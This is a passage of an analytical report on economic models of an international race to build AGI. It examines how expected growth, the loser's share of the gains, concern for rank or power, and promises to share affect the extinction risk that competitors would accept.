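If they do, the follower gains more by overtaking and is harder to deter. Solving the equation again with this change gives 239 units of AI use at 10% growth instead of 140, and a 9% chance of survival instead of 25%. At 20% growth the figures are 169 units and 18%, and at 30% they are 146 units and 23%.

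Faster growth still reduces AI use, so the main result holds. But the explanation changes, because the follower no longer gives up at a fixed level of wealth. Faster growth makes everyone richer but also makes overtaking more profitable, so the leader has to go further before the follower gives up. The race also remains more dangerous than the planner's choice at any realistic growth rate, so survival keeps rising with growth.

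### Growth that arrives anyway

In this model, people get rich only by using AI, and using it also puts them in danger. But competitors might expect most of the growth to come no matter how hard they race, for example from AI systems that already exist. The thesis doesn't consider this case, but its formulas can be adapted to it.

Suppose first that this other growth multiplies everyone's consumption by G, and AI use adds to it as before. Then log G is added to ū in both formulas. With g at 10%, tenfold growth from other sources lowers AI use in the race from 140 units to 117 and raises the chance of survival from 25% to 31%. Thousandfold growth lowers AI use to 71 units and raises the chance of survival to 49%. The planner also uses less AI, stopping at 17 units with tenfold growth and using none with thousandfold growth. This is a purer wealth effect than Currie's, because being richer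 no longer comes with a larger reward for taking risks.

Now suppose that racing brings no growth and only decides who gets the larger share. Wealth then can't build up during the race, so the follower is deterred either from the start or never. With a lead of 5 units, overtaking carries a 4.9% risk. Under logarithmic utility, the follower would accept a risk of up to 5.9% if it expected no growth, but only 4.3% if it expected tenfold growth. Expecting growth therefore prevents the race, and the leader can stay ahead without using any AI.

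When the lead is only 1.8 units, overtaking carries a 1.8% risk, and tenfold growth isn't enough to stop the follower if utility is logarithmic. The race then doesn't end on its own, because racing doesn't make anyone rich enough to quit. If γ is 2, tenfold growth is enough, because the follower would accept a risk of at most 0.6%.

### A poorer follower

Currie also lets the competitors start with different levels of consumption. If the follower starts at c₂, where the leader's starting level is 1, the amount of AI use needed to deter it becomes

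a_NE = [−log(1 − b) / (1 − e^(−σΔ)) − ū − log c₂] / g

Since c₂ is below 1, its logarithm is negative and the follower stays in the race longer. A follower that starts with half the leader's consumption gives up at 147 units instead of 140, and one that starts with a quarter gives up at 154. The differences are small because both followers must reach the same wealth before they give up, and doubling consumption takes only 7 units at 10% growth.

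Poverty and a technological lag may go together. Currie therefore links them by defining the lead as the amount of AI use that would raise the follower's consumption to the leader's, so that

Δ = −log(c₂) / g

A larger lead then has two effects. It makes overtaking riskier, but it also leaves the follower poorer, with less to lose. The formula for a_NE is the original one plus Δ. The added risk nearly always has the larger effect, so a larger lead still makes the race safer.

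Currie finds that the second effect can dominate in extreme cases, in which a poorer follower races so hard that a larger lead makes things worse. The follower may want growth so much that it races just to force the leader to use more AI. With g at 10% and σ at 1%, this requires the follower's consumption to be less than about 1.2% of the leader's. China is far richer than that relative to the United States.

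The comparison suggests that expected growth would affect competitors differently if they started from different positions. In Currie's model, the race depends on the follower's wealth, not the leader's, as long as the leader has to worry about being overtaken. Making the leader richer therefore doesn't reduce racing by a follower that stays poor.

### Would this be what deters a competitor?

Currie doubts it, because in the model, overtaking the leader adds the same 1.8% risk whether the leader has used ten units of AI or a hundred. Since the added risk never grows, only a declining interest in the prize can deter the follower. Currie expects the main deterrent in practice to be that each further step is more dangerous than the last. For example, a company that has already skipped most of its safety tests may be taking a much larger risk by skipping the rest.

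To represent this, Currie suggests replacing the survival formula with

S = e^(−σa²)

which makes each unit more dangerous than the one before it. A footnote then gives a formula for a_NE in which growth doesn't appear. If it were right, growth would have no effect on the amount of AI needed to deter a follower. But the formula follows only if the loser gets a fraction 1 − b of the winner's *utility*, whereas the model gives it that fraction of the winner's consumption.

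Growth still matters when the loser's consumption is put back into the model. If σ is 0.0001 and the other numbers stay the same, the follower gives up at 74 units with 10% growth, and 58% of races end in survival. With 20% growth, it gives up at 57 units, and 72% end in survival. The growing danger explains part of why the follower gives up, and wealth explains the rest.

Currie also finds that more dangerous AI can lead to a better outcome. In the original version, with 10% growth, the leader's expected utility is 7.3 if each unit of AI use carries a 0.5% risk. It falls to 4.5 if the risk is 2%, but rises to 6 if the risk is 4%, because the danger then deters the follower from racing and the leader doesn't use AI at all. Currie also says that the chance of survival is lowest at intermediate levels of danger. That is correct when γ is 2, but with logarithmic utility the formula gives a chance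 of survival that rises as AI becomes more dangerous, from 18% to 44% to 100% in these three cases.

Danger can deter only competitors who know about it, so Currie considers public awareness of AI risk especially valuable. But if competitors disagree about the risk, the one who underestimates it most may go ahead while the others hold back. Expected wealth can likewise deter only competitors who believe growth will be fast after AGI, since the others have no reason to feel rich.

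### Paying for safety and speed

In the thesis's second model, each competitor divides its output between consumption, safety research and computing power, and the first to accumulate enough computing power builds AGI. A competitor that spends more on computing power reaches that amount sooner but has less time for safety research.

Currie sets the follower's price of computing power at 1.6 times the leader's, to represent America's advantage over China. In the model, a country takes about seven years to build AGI if it spends 2% of its GDP on AI, and about five if it spends 4%. The risk of extinction is 90% without any safety research, and research can lower it to 9% at best.

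The leader chooses first and can deter the follower in two ways. It can spend more on computing power, which makes overtaking more expensive, or more on safety, which makes losing less frightening for the follower. The leader has to spend a great deal on safety to keep the race slow without losing it. Currie imagines China agreeing not to race if the United States takes enough precautions.

What the leader must do to get that agreement depends on b. If money were no concern, a follower that would lose 30% of the value of the future by coming second would accept defeat only if the leader's AGI were at least 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as likely to be safe as its own. If the follower's AGI had a 60% chance of being safe, the leader's would need about 86%. If the follower's had more than a 70% chance, no amount of safety research by the leader would be enough, and it would have to make the race too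 expensive instead.

In equilibrium, AGI arrives sooner than a planner would choose and the risk is higher, even though the leader may spend more on safety as well as on computing power. Currie concludes that this model generally confirms the simpler one. It can't confirm the wealth effect on the gap between winning and losing, though, because of how it defines the loser's payoff. The winner gets a future worth V, measured in utility, and the loser gets

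(1 − b) × V

In the simpler model, the loser got 1 − b of the winner's consumption. Changing this assumption reverses the effect of growth on the gap between winner and loser.

The thesis sets γ at 1.5 in this model. The figures that follow are original calculations, which set the utility of life at the starting level at 6, as before, and discount future utility at 1% a year. V is 600 without growth and 782 with growth of 20% a year after AGI. These values give the following gap between winning and losing.

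| What the loser gets | Gap without growth | Gap with 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the winner's utility | 180 | 235 |
| 70% of the winner's consumption | 39 | 3.5 |

If the loser gets 70% of the winner's utility, growth widens the utility gap between them by 30%, so the follower will give up more consumption today to win. But the largest extra risk of extinction it would accept is 30%, however fast the economy grows. If the loser instead gets 70% of the winner's consumption, growth shrinks the utility gap to less than a tenth of its former size.

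The loser fares very differently under the two rules. With γ at 1.5, yearly utility can't rise above 8, so a loser who gets 70% of the winner's utility can never get more than 5.6, which is the utility of consuming 0.69 units a year. However rich the winner becomes, the loser under that rule consumes less than people did before AGI.

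## Whether the loser shares in the growth

The prospect of growth makes a competitor less willing to risk extinction only if it expects to be rich even after losing. If the winner keeps all the growth, the prospect makes a competitor more willing to risk extinction. Suppose the loser still consumes 1 unit, today's level, while the winner consumes G. The largest extra risk worth taking to turn certain defeat into certain victory is, as before, 1 − u(loser)/u(winner). The table compares this case with the earlier one, in which the loser consumed 70% as much as the winner. Life at today's consumption level again has a utility of 6. The figures are this report's own calculations.

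| Curvature (γ) | Loser gets 70%, tenfold growth | Loser gets 70%, thousandfold growth | Loser stays at 1, tenfold growth | Loser stays at 1, thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 60% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 15% | 42% | 91% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 2.8% | 28% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.006% | 13% | 14% |

With logarithmic utility, tenfold growth lowers the acceptable risk from 5.9% to 4.3% if the loser keeps its 70%, but raises it to 28% if the loser gets none of the growth. With γ at 2 and no growth for the loser, the acceptable risk levels off near 14% as growth increases, because utility has a ceiling. That is still more than 2,000 times the risk the same competitor would accept if both sides shared in thousandfold growth.

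Between these cases, there is a share for the loser at which growth leaves the acceptable risk unchanged. With tenfold growth, that share is about 61% of what the winner gets if utility is logarithmic, but only 17%, or 1.7 units, if γ is 2. With thousandfold growth, the shares are 46% and 0.2%. A competitor with a γ of 2 therefore becomes more careful as long as losing would roughly double its present consumption, however far ahead the winner is.

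Losing could also leave people poorer than they are today. Higher curvature then increases the risk a competitor would accept, because it makes poverty much worse while great riches add little. If the loser fell to a quarter of today's consumption and the winner enjoyed tenfold growth, a competitor with logarithmic utility would accept a 44% risk of extinction to avoid losing, and one with γ at 2 would accept 57%. If losing meant a seventh of today's consumption, the competitor with γ at 2 would have zero utility, the same as in extinction, so it would take any gamble that offered some chance of winning.

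### Growth that spreads by itself

Past innovators have kept very little of what their innovations were worth. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus for American business outside farming since the Second World War. Innovators capture about 7% of the benefit at first, but their share falls over time, and they get about 2.2% over the life of an innovation. Nearly all the rest goes to their customers.

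Nordhaus compares this with what investors seemed to believe during the dot-com boom. If productivity growth in the "new economy" had jumped from 5% to 15% a year, and its entrepreneurs could have kept 90% of the benefit, their firms would have gained about $6 trillion in value. Such firms did gain close to that amount between 1995 and 2000, so investors may have priced the boom as if the winners would keep almost everything. Competitors in a race to AGI could make the same mistake, and they would race based on the share they expected the winner to keep, whatever it turned out to be.

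If AGI followed Nordhaus's pattern across borders, the loser of the race would gain almost as much as the winner. Suppose two countries are the same size, the winner's companies keep 2.2% of the gains, and customers in the two countries split the rest evenly. The loser then gains 96% as much as the winner. If each country starts out consuming 1 unit and the winner's consumption grows tenfold, the winner ends up with 10 units and the loser with 9.6.

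But Nordhaus measured how firms and their customers divide the benefit, and most of those customers were in the same country as the firms. A foreign customer benefits only if the winner is willing to sell. A government that regards AGI as a weapon may refuse to export it, or may sell only older versions.

Technology has also spread very unevenly between countries. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* notes that output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Japan's recovery after 1945, from which Currie derives the 30% figure for b, is a more hopeful precedent. It may also be more relevant, because a country that comes second in the race to AGI would have its own engineers, factories and computing power. However, Japan is a single case, and the victors in that war chose to be lenient.

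### Leads that compound

Imitation narrows a lead only if the follower can copy faster than the leader advances. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a leader could pull away without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. If two economies follow the same path a year apart, steady growth of 30% a year keeps the leader 1.3 times as rich as the follower. But AGI might make growth speed up. Once growth reached 900% a year, the same one-year lead would make the leader ten times as rich. Forethought concludes that the leading country could end up producing more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to.

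The follower might also lose its usual ways of catching up, such as spying. In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the important secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if the others didn't attack it or cut off its trade.

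Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, works out when an early lead lasts. Two blocs compete, and AI can replace human labour completely. The model follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. After the initial head start ends, and while hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change each year by

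quality gap: λₓ × (quality gap) + β × (use gap)

use gap: ρ × (quality gap) + λ_z × (use gap)

Imitation and diffusion make λₓ and λ_z negative, which shrinks the gaps. The other two terms widen them: β is how much wide use teaches developers about improving their AI, and ρ is how much better AI encourages wider use. The lead compounds if

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

Suppose imitation alone would halve each gap in about three and a half years, so that λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2. Their product is 0.04, so β and ρ of 0.3 each, whose product is 0.09, are enough to make the lead grow. The lead also compounds in an intelligence explosion, where λₓ is positive because better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than the follower can copy. When hardware is scarce, the lead can also grow because the leader spends its higher income on chips and data centres that the follower can't afford.

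Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying settings and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about 21% of them, the two blocs converged. In another 28%, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. In the remaining 51%, the leader was at least 100 times as rich. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

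These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The values of λₓ ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, which built an intelligence explosion into about five-eighths of the simulations. Judging by the counts in the report, about 78% of those simulations ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The upper limit of 0.5 depends on several assumptions, including that the follower can't obtain a quarter of the leader's speed-up in software research. The more useful result is that the loser probably falls far behind if AI can improve itself faster than rivals can copy it, and that extreme gaps are otherwise rare.

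The loser can be much poorer than the winner and still be richer than today. If growth makes the winner a thousand times richer and the loser has a hundredth as much, the loser is still ten times richer than today. In that case, a competitor with a γ of 2 would accept only a 1.4% risk of extinction to avoid losing, while one with logarithmic utility would accept 36%. Sytsma's model includes the gap between winner and loser but doesn't specify how rich the loser becomes.

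Followers who see a lead compounding may also try to stop it. Sytsma tested what happens if a follower starts obstructing the leader's research and hardware supply once the leader is five times richer. Without an intelligence explosion, strong obstruction prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases that would otherwise have reached one, but with an explosion it did so in only 12%. Obstruction worked better when it began earlier, so a country that fears an explosion has a reason to race or resort to sabotage before it knows whether one is coming.

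### Whether winning brings domination

Sytsma distinguishes economic dominance from the power to coerce. Governments are driven mostly by fear of coercion, and *Against racing to AGI* questions whether coming first would be enough to dominate. It ranks AI capabilities in numbered levels. A country at level 30 might well overpower one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics could hold back their production.

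A large lead may be hard to get. Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. Followers can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's. They can also steal the leader's models. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level 5 would keep out a determined state. If theft failed, a desperate rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

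*Against racing to AGI* grants that an intelligence explosion would weaken some of these arguments. But it argues that such an explosion would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would dominate.

Copying and theft give the follower part of the growth, but bombing a data centre only takes growth away from the leader, and if humans lose control of AI, both sides may get nothing. The last two possibilities weaken the case for racing by reducing the expected value of winning, but they don't make the loser better off.

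The follower's nuclear weapons might matter more, since they limit what a winner could do to it. Rendall and colleagues report a disagreement about whether superintelligence could overcome them, perhaps by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile shield. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. If Fearon is right, a loser could remain independent even with a much smaller economy, and fear of subjugation would stop being a reason to race, provided the follower believed this before the race was over.

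### What a smaller prize does for a pause

The loser's share also affects whether countries can sustain a moratorium on superintelligence. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the loser goes without a fraction W of what a safe win is worth, and a catastrophe costs C times as much as a safe win is worth. If the rival pauses, a country should pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

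The 0.15 is the risk of catastrophe if a racing country wins. The rival's chance of winning is its chance when both sides make the same choice. B measures how much speed a country gains by racing and is 1.5 in the main example. A similar formula applies when the rival is racing. For two evenly matched countries, the formulas give these thresholds for C.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Harm needed to pause if the rival pauses | Harm needed to pause if the rival races |
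|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | None | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | None | None |

"None" means that a country should pause even if a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race and getting nothing. When the loser keeps most of the benefit, a country that causes a catastrophe gives up a good outcome it would have had anyway.

Sharing makes the most difference to the country that is behind. If the leader would win 80% of the time when both countries make the same choice, the follower joins a pause only once C reaches 3.1 with W at 1, but a C of 0.2 is enough with W at 0.3. The leader needs almost no persuading in either case because it expects to win after the pause.

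As before, evenly matched countries need trust to pause once the largest acceptable risk passes 10%, and they race once it passes 39%. If the loser gets none of the growth and utility is logarithmic, tenfold growth raises that risk above 10% and thousandfold growth raises it above 39%. With γ at 2, growth raises it above 10% but not above 39%.

In this model, work resumes after the pause and somebody still wins. A pause in which nobody builds AGI at all gives different incentives. Suppose that AGI would kill everyone with probability q, whoever built it. A country that keeps the pause has today's utility of 6, and one that breaks it alone gets (1 − q) × u(winner). Breaking the pause is a mistake if q is above

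1 − 6 / u(winner)

This is the formula behind the last two columns of the first table, since a loser whose consumption stays at today's level is as well off as if nobody had built AGI. With logarithmic utility and tenfold growth, each country would rather keep a mutual pause than break it when q is above 28%. With γ at 2, the threshold is 13%.

Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side wants to pause if the other will and to race if the other won't, so whether they pause depends on whether each trusts the other to do the same.

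The loser's share doesn't appear in this threshold, because a country that breaks the pause expects to win. A larger share for the loser therefore doesn't make breaking the pause less tempting, but it does make keeping the pause less frightening, because a country loses less if its rival cheats. If that country had also been building, it would have had an even chance of winning, so by pausing it gives up half the gap in utility between winning and losing, multiplied by the chance that AGI is safe. With logarithmic utility and tenfold growth, half the gap is 1.15 if the loser gets none of the growth and 0.18 if the loser gets 70%.

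### Promises to share

If growth won't spread by itself, the winner could promise to share it. Under a windfall clause, an AI company would commit in advance to giving away part of any enormous profits. Governments could make benefit-sharing agreements, in which the country that built AGI would owe the others money, computing power or access to its systems.

The transfer needed depends heavily on the curvature of utility. Suppose two countries of equal size expect tenfold growth for the winner only, and they want a transfer large enough to bring the acceptable risk back to its level without growth. With logarithmic utility, the winner has to hand over about 32% of its consumption. With γ = 2, it has to hand over 7%, or about 0.1% if growth is thousandfold.

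But the loser has to believe it will get the money. The eventual winner makes its promise while it still needs the other side's restraint, and would pay only after it no longer does. *Against racing to AGI* proposes verification, to show whether each side is keeping an agreement, and enforcement, to punish a side that isn't. It acknowledges that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement, and suggests severe economic sanctions. Sanctions might deter a country from cheating during the race, but they would matter much less to a country that had already won and produced most of the world's goods.

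The next table, also an original calculation, assumes tenfold growth and a promise to give the loser 70% of the winner's consumption. It shows the level of confidence in that promise at which the loser accepts the same extinction risk as it would without growth. If the loser is less confident than that, growth makes the race more dangerous.

| If the winner breaks the promise | Confidence needed, γ = 1 | Confidence needed, γ = 2 |
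|---|---|---|
| The loser stays at today's consumption | 93% | 48% |
| The loser's life is worth no more than extinction | 98% | 93% |

If losing the race would bring only disappointment, the loser needs just moderate trust that the winner will share the growth, provided that extra wealth matters much less to the loser as it gets richer. If the loser fears enslavement or destruction, it needs to be nearly certain of the winner's promise, whatever its preferences about wealth. Currie doubts that an American promise of growth could win that much trust from China.

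A defender of sharing could reply that China wouldn't have to rely entirely on American promises, because trade and copying would bring it part of the growth anyway and its nuclear weapons give it some protection against the worst outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* also points out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War. These replies are reasonable if China expects a slow transition to AGI in which the technology spreads between countries. But they would do little to persuade a Chinese government that expected an intelligence explosion, or one that cared about its rank even when its people were well off.

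Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could itself help countries monitor agreements and make binding commitments. For instance, an AI system that both sides had inspected might carry out the transfers without anyone being able to stop it. But the two sides need the commitment while they are still racing. Unless weaker AI could do the job earlier, the system would arrive too late to influence the race, and the winner would control it.

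A promise to share the growth is most convincing if the leader has already started to keep it. The leader could give the follower chips, shares in its AI companies or access to its best models before anyone has AGI. But such gifts also help the follower catch up. Currie recommends reducing hostility between the competitors and also refusing to sell American chips to China, but that refusal could easily undo any reduction in hostility.

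Currie's race model allows a rough comparison. In it, the follower gives up once the value of a year of life reaches about

b / (σ × Δ)

where σ is the extinction risk from each unit of AI use and Δ is the lead. Halving both b and the lead therefore changes very little. In the main example, with b at 0.3 and a lead of 1.8, the chance of survival is 25%. If gifts to the follower halved the lead but persuaded it that b would be only 0.1, the chance would rise to 56%. If they brought b down only to 0.2, it would fall to 15%. The gifts make the race safer only if they cut b to about 0.16 or less.

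## Competitors who want rank, power or unlimited resources

The wealth effect depends on competitors wanting goods and services for themselves and valuing each extra unit less than the last. This may not be true of a government that wants to outrank its rival, a ruler who wants control, or a founder devoted to a cause.

### Rank

Suppose a competitor cares only about how its consumption compares with its rival's:

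u = ū + log(own consumption / rival's consumption)

The winner consumes G and the loser (1 − b)G, so G cancels out of the ratio. The gain from winning is −2 log(1 − b), which is 0.71 when b is 0.3. If ū is 6, the winner has a utility of 6.36 and the loser 5.64. The competitor would accept an extra 11% risk of extinction to turn certain defeat into certain victory. That figure is the same whether growth is tenfold or thousandfold, so a richer future makes the competitor neither more nor less willing to race.

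The acceptable risk changes if growth alters the ratio between the winner's resources and the loser's. If the winner had 10 units and the loser only 1, it would rise to 55%. Wealth that arrives before AGI also matters, because it makes spending on rank less painful, as in Schroyen and Treich's model of a contest for prestige.

Few competitors care only about rank, but many care about it somewhat. *The impact of altruism and envy on competitive behavior and satisfaction* (Lehmann, 2001) found in a sample of 200 people that competitors' satisfaction depended heavily on how their payoff compared with the other side's. The next table is an original calculation for a competitor with a γ of 2 and a small added concern for rank, equal to a tenth of the logarithm in the formula above.

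| Growth after AGI | Acceptable extinction risk, consumption only | With a small concern for rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Tenfold | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Thousandfold | 0.006% | 1.0% |

Concern for rank hardly matters without growth, but with thousandfold growth it accounts for nearly all of the remaining willingness to take risks. Drexler concedes that status is harder to share than goods, and the table suggests that even a mild desire for status would keep some of the race going in a very rich world.

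### The dispute over relative gains

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether states care more about doing well or about doing better than others. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the realist view that states worry about their relative position because no world government protects them. A state may therefore turn down a profitable agreement if its partner would profit more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's formula for a state's utility, which in simpler notation is

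U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap.

Under this formula, the gain from winning a race to AGI is b × G × (1 + 2k). With b at 0.3 and k at 0.7, the gain is 0.72 without growth and 7.2 with tenfold growth. Growth raises the stakes proportionally for a competitor that cares about the difference between the two sides, but has no effect on one that cares about the ratio. If k is above 2.3, growth also makes losing worse. With k at 3, the loser's utility falls from −0.2 to −2 as its consumption rises from 0.7 to 7.

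Lieshout objects that the formula doesn't always produce the behaviour Grieco wants to explain. If a state gets 25 from an agreement and its partner gets 60, Grieco's verbal rule implies that the state will refuse. But with k at 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it should accept. Lieshout also points out that the choice depends on what happens without an agreement. A state facing certain destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more. By the same reasoning, a government that thought an unrestrained race would probably kill everyone could accept a treaty that favoured its rival.

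Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. Suppose an agreement gives one state 3 and its partner 5. If there are no other states, the first only loses ground, falling 2 behind its partner. If there are eight others that gain nothing, it also gains 3 on each of them. The United States and China are close to the two-state case, while AI companies have several rivals.

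Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern with relative gains to the constraints on states rather than their preferences. A state that wants only its own prosperity still has to worry about a rival's gains if the rival can turn them into force and take that prosperity away. If the rival would lose more than it gained by using force, the same state can ignore the gap. On this view, k results from these constraints, and AGI could raise it by making conquest easier or lower it by making conquest harder.

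In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case, and that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. In the blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist largely sides with Powell and adds that repeated games can mislead people about cooperation. Two players who keep meeting can punish each other for cheating, but if one can eliminate the other, there is no next round. The same would apply to a race to AGI if the winner gained lasting control.

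Powell's account seems the most useful for AGI, because it explains why the same government might tolerate a rival's lead in car exports but not in AI. It doesn't cover pride, though, and some leaders may want to be first even when nobody threatens them.

### Power and security

Growth can give everyone more goods but not more control over everyone else. If one government can overrule another, the second can't also overrule the first, however rich both become. Control also protects whatever else a competitor has, and growth gives the competitor more to protect.

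Suppose the loser would get 70% of the winner's consumption but also face a 10% chance of being conquered, after which life would be worth no more than extinction. The table shows the utility gain from winning and the largest acceptable extinction risk. These figures are also original calculations.

| Growth after AGI | Gain, γ = 1 | Acceptable risk, γ = 1 | Gain, γ = 2 | Acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
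|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 15.4% | 0.99 | 16.4% |
| Tenfold | 1.15 | 13.9% | 0.73 | 10.6% |
| Thousandfold | 1.61 | 12.5% | 0.70 | 10.0% |

As growth increases, the acceptable risk falls and levels off near 10%, the chance of conquest. People who are rich either way will hardly risk death for a larger share, but they will risk it to avoid conquest if they consider that just as bad. With logarithmic utility, growth also makes winning more valuable, because conquered people lose a better life. A competitor with this utility would spend more money on the race while accepting slightly less risk.

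Drexler replies that secure defences could allow a neighbour to become much richer without becoming dangerous. If defences cut the chance of conquest from 10% to 1%, a competitor with a γ of 2 that expected tenfold growth would accept a risk of 1.6% instead of 10.6%. Without growth, the same defences would lower the accepted risk only from 16.4% to 8.1%, because the competitor would still want the larger share. Defences and growth together therefore reduce the accepted risk much more than either does alone.

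However, *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) challenges the usual belief that the world is safer when defence has the advantage. It uses a formal model and historical cases to argue that a stronger offence can sometimes lead to better outcomes. The model builds on *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), in which two states arm partly because weapons give them influence over disputes that never lead to war. Arming to deter an attack also uses up money, which makes peace less attractive and so makes more deterrence necessary. Rivals could therefore keep building AI for military purposes even if neither wanted to conquer the other.

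Sharing the wealth doesn't remove this problem if power is distributed very differently from wealth. Powell (1996) argues that the probability of war depends on the gap between each state's share of the benefits and what it could expect to get by force. Suppose two countries split the world's output equally, but AGI gives one of them a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the output. Counting only output, that country could expect about 72% of the current total from fighting, compared with 50% from peace. If the war would destroy half the output, it could expect only 45% from fighting, and the equal split could last. A winner's promise to share is more believable when it would lose a lot by taking the wealth back.

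### Causes that can use any amount of resources

Some people want as much of the universe as possible for a purpose, such as creating happy lives. If twice the resources achieve twice as much, their utility is linear in resources, and the stakes rise in proportion to the size of the future.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason why extreme wealth would make even aims that seem unusual, like these, more important. People who become millions of times richer will soon have all they want of most things, and will spend the rest on whatever they tire of most slowly. That might be helping others, but it could also be filling galaxies with copies of themselves, building shrines to themselves, or owning more giant artworks than a rival. Forethought doubts that wealth alone will make people generous, since billionaires give away only about 6% of the yearly income their fortunes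 could produce.

The wealth effect can therefore reverse. For example, a competitor with a γ of 2 might also have a cause and value each unit of resources spent on it at 0.0001. This competitor spends the first 100 units on ordinary consumption. Beyond that, another unit of consumption is worth less than a unit spent on the cause, so all further wealth goes to the cause. The figures below assume that each competitor has its own cause and that the loser has 70% as much as the winner.

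| Growth after AGI | Utility gain from winning | Acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 7.1% |
| Tenfold | 0.043 | 0.6% |
| Hundredfold | 0.004 | 0.06% |
| Thousandfold | 0.03 | 0.4% |
| Millionfold | 30 | 28% |

If income grows by up to a hundredfold, this competitor behaves like anyone else with a γ of 2. Someone who studied its choices at today's income, or even at ten times that, would never notice the cause. If income grows a millionfold, the cause determines nearly all of its decision, and the risk it will accept approaches 30%.

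The loser in this example places no value on what the winner does with its resources, but someone with an impartial aim might. A person who wants a universe full of flourishing people, and thinks a rival's future would be 95% as good as their own, should accept at most a 5% risk of extinction to win, even if the winner takes everything. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the future. For such people, the equivalent of b is how much worse they expect the rival's values to be, so the altruists who would accept the most risk of extinction are leaders convinced that the other side would waste the universe.

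Forethought argues that people with unusual values generally shouldn't seek as much power as they can. One reason is that an ordinary person can usually do more good by slightly improving the chances of a good future for everyone than by seeking power. Forethought makes an exception for people who could enormously multiply their own power, and the head of a leading AI company might expect to do that by winning the race.

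### Bargains between unlimited aims

Competitors who value twice the resources exactly twice as much are indifferent between a certain half of the universe and an even chance of all of it. They could still agree not to race, because extinction would leave them both with nothing. Suppose a race carries a 15% risk of extinction, and the leader would win 80% of the races that end safely. On average, the leader can expect 68% of the universe from racing and the follower 17%. Both do better under any agreement that avoids the race and gives the leader between 68% and 83% and the follower the rest.

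The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites Fearon for the principle that two states with perfect information should prefer negotiating to fighting, and should divide the stakes roughly according to each side's chance of winning. But rivals in an AI race are unlikely to agree on those chances. If the follower thinks it would win 40% of the time, it will demand at least 34% of the stakes. The leader's 68% brings the total to 102%, so no division can satisfy both.

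Trade could also increase what each side gets. In *Moral Trade*, Ord uses the term for exchanges that people with different moral views each feel make the world better. Some views are easy to combine. If one group wants a pleasant life in the Milky Way and another wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings, the first can have our galaxy and the second the rest. Forethought thinks trade is much harder when both sides have straight-line preferences, because the best use of a galaxy on one view is probably close to worthless on the other. Two groups that both value worship but believe in different deities may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

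Competitors have more to gain from an agreement if they also care a little about the same thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

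Such a deal is worthwhile only if the number of people taking part, multiplied by the relative value of the shared good, is more than 1. For two rulers with the same preferences, the result would be 0.002, so both would go on making copies. In another of Forethought's examples, 10 billion people share $100 trillion. They spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they coordinate and nothing if they don't. If one person controls everything, that person also spends nothing on it.

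This gives a competitor with unlimited aims a reason to care who it loses to. A country with many citizens who share some of the competitor's values, and can vote to tax themselves to promote those values, might use most of the universe in ways the competitor would welcome, while a handful of people who had seized control probably wouldn't. A credible commitment to spread power widely could therefore reduce racing where a promise of consumption couldn't.

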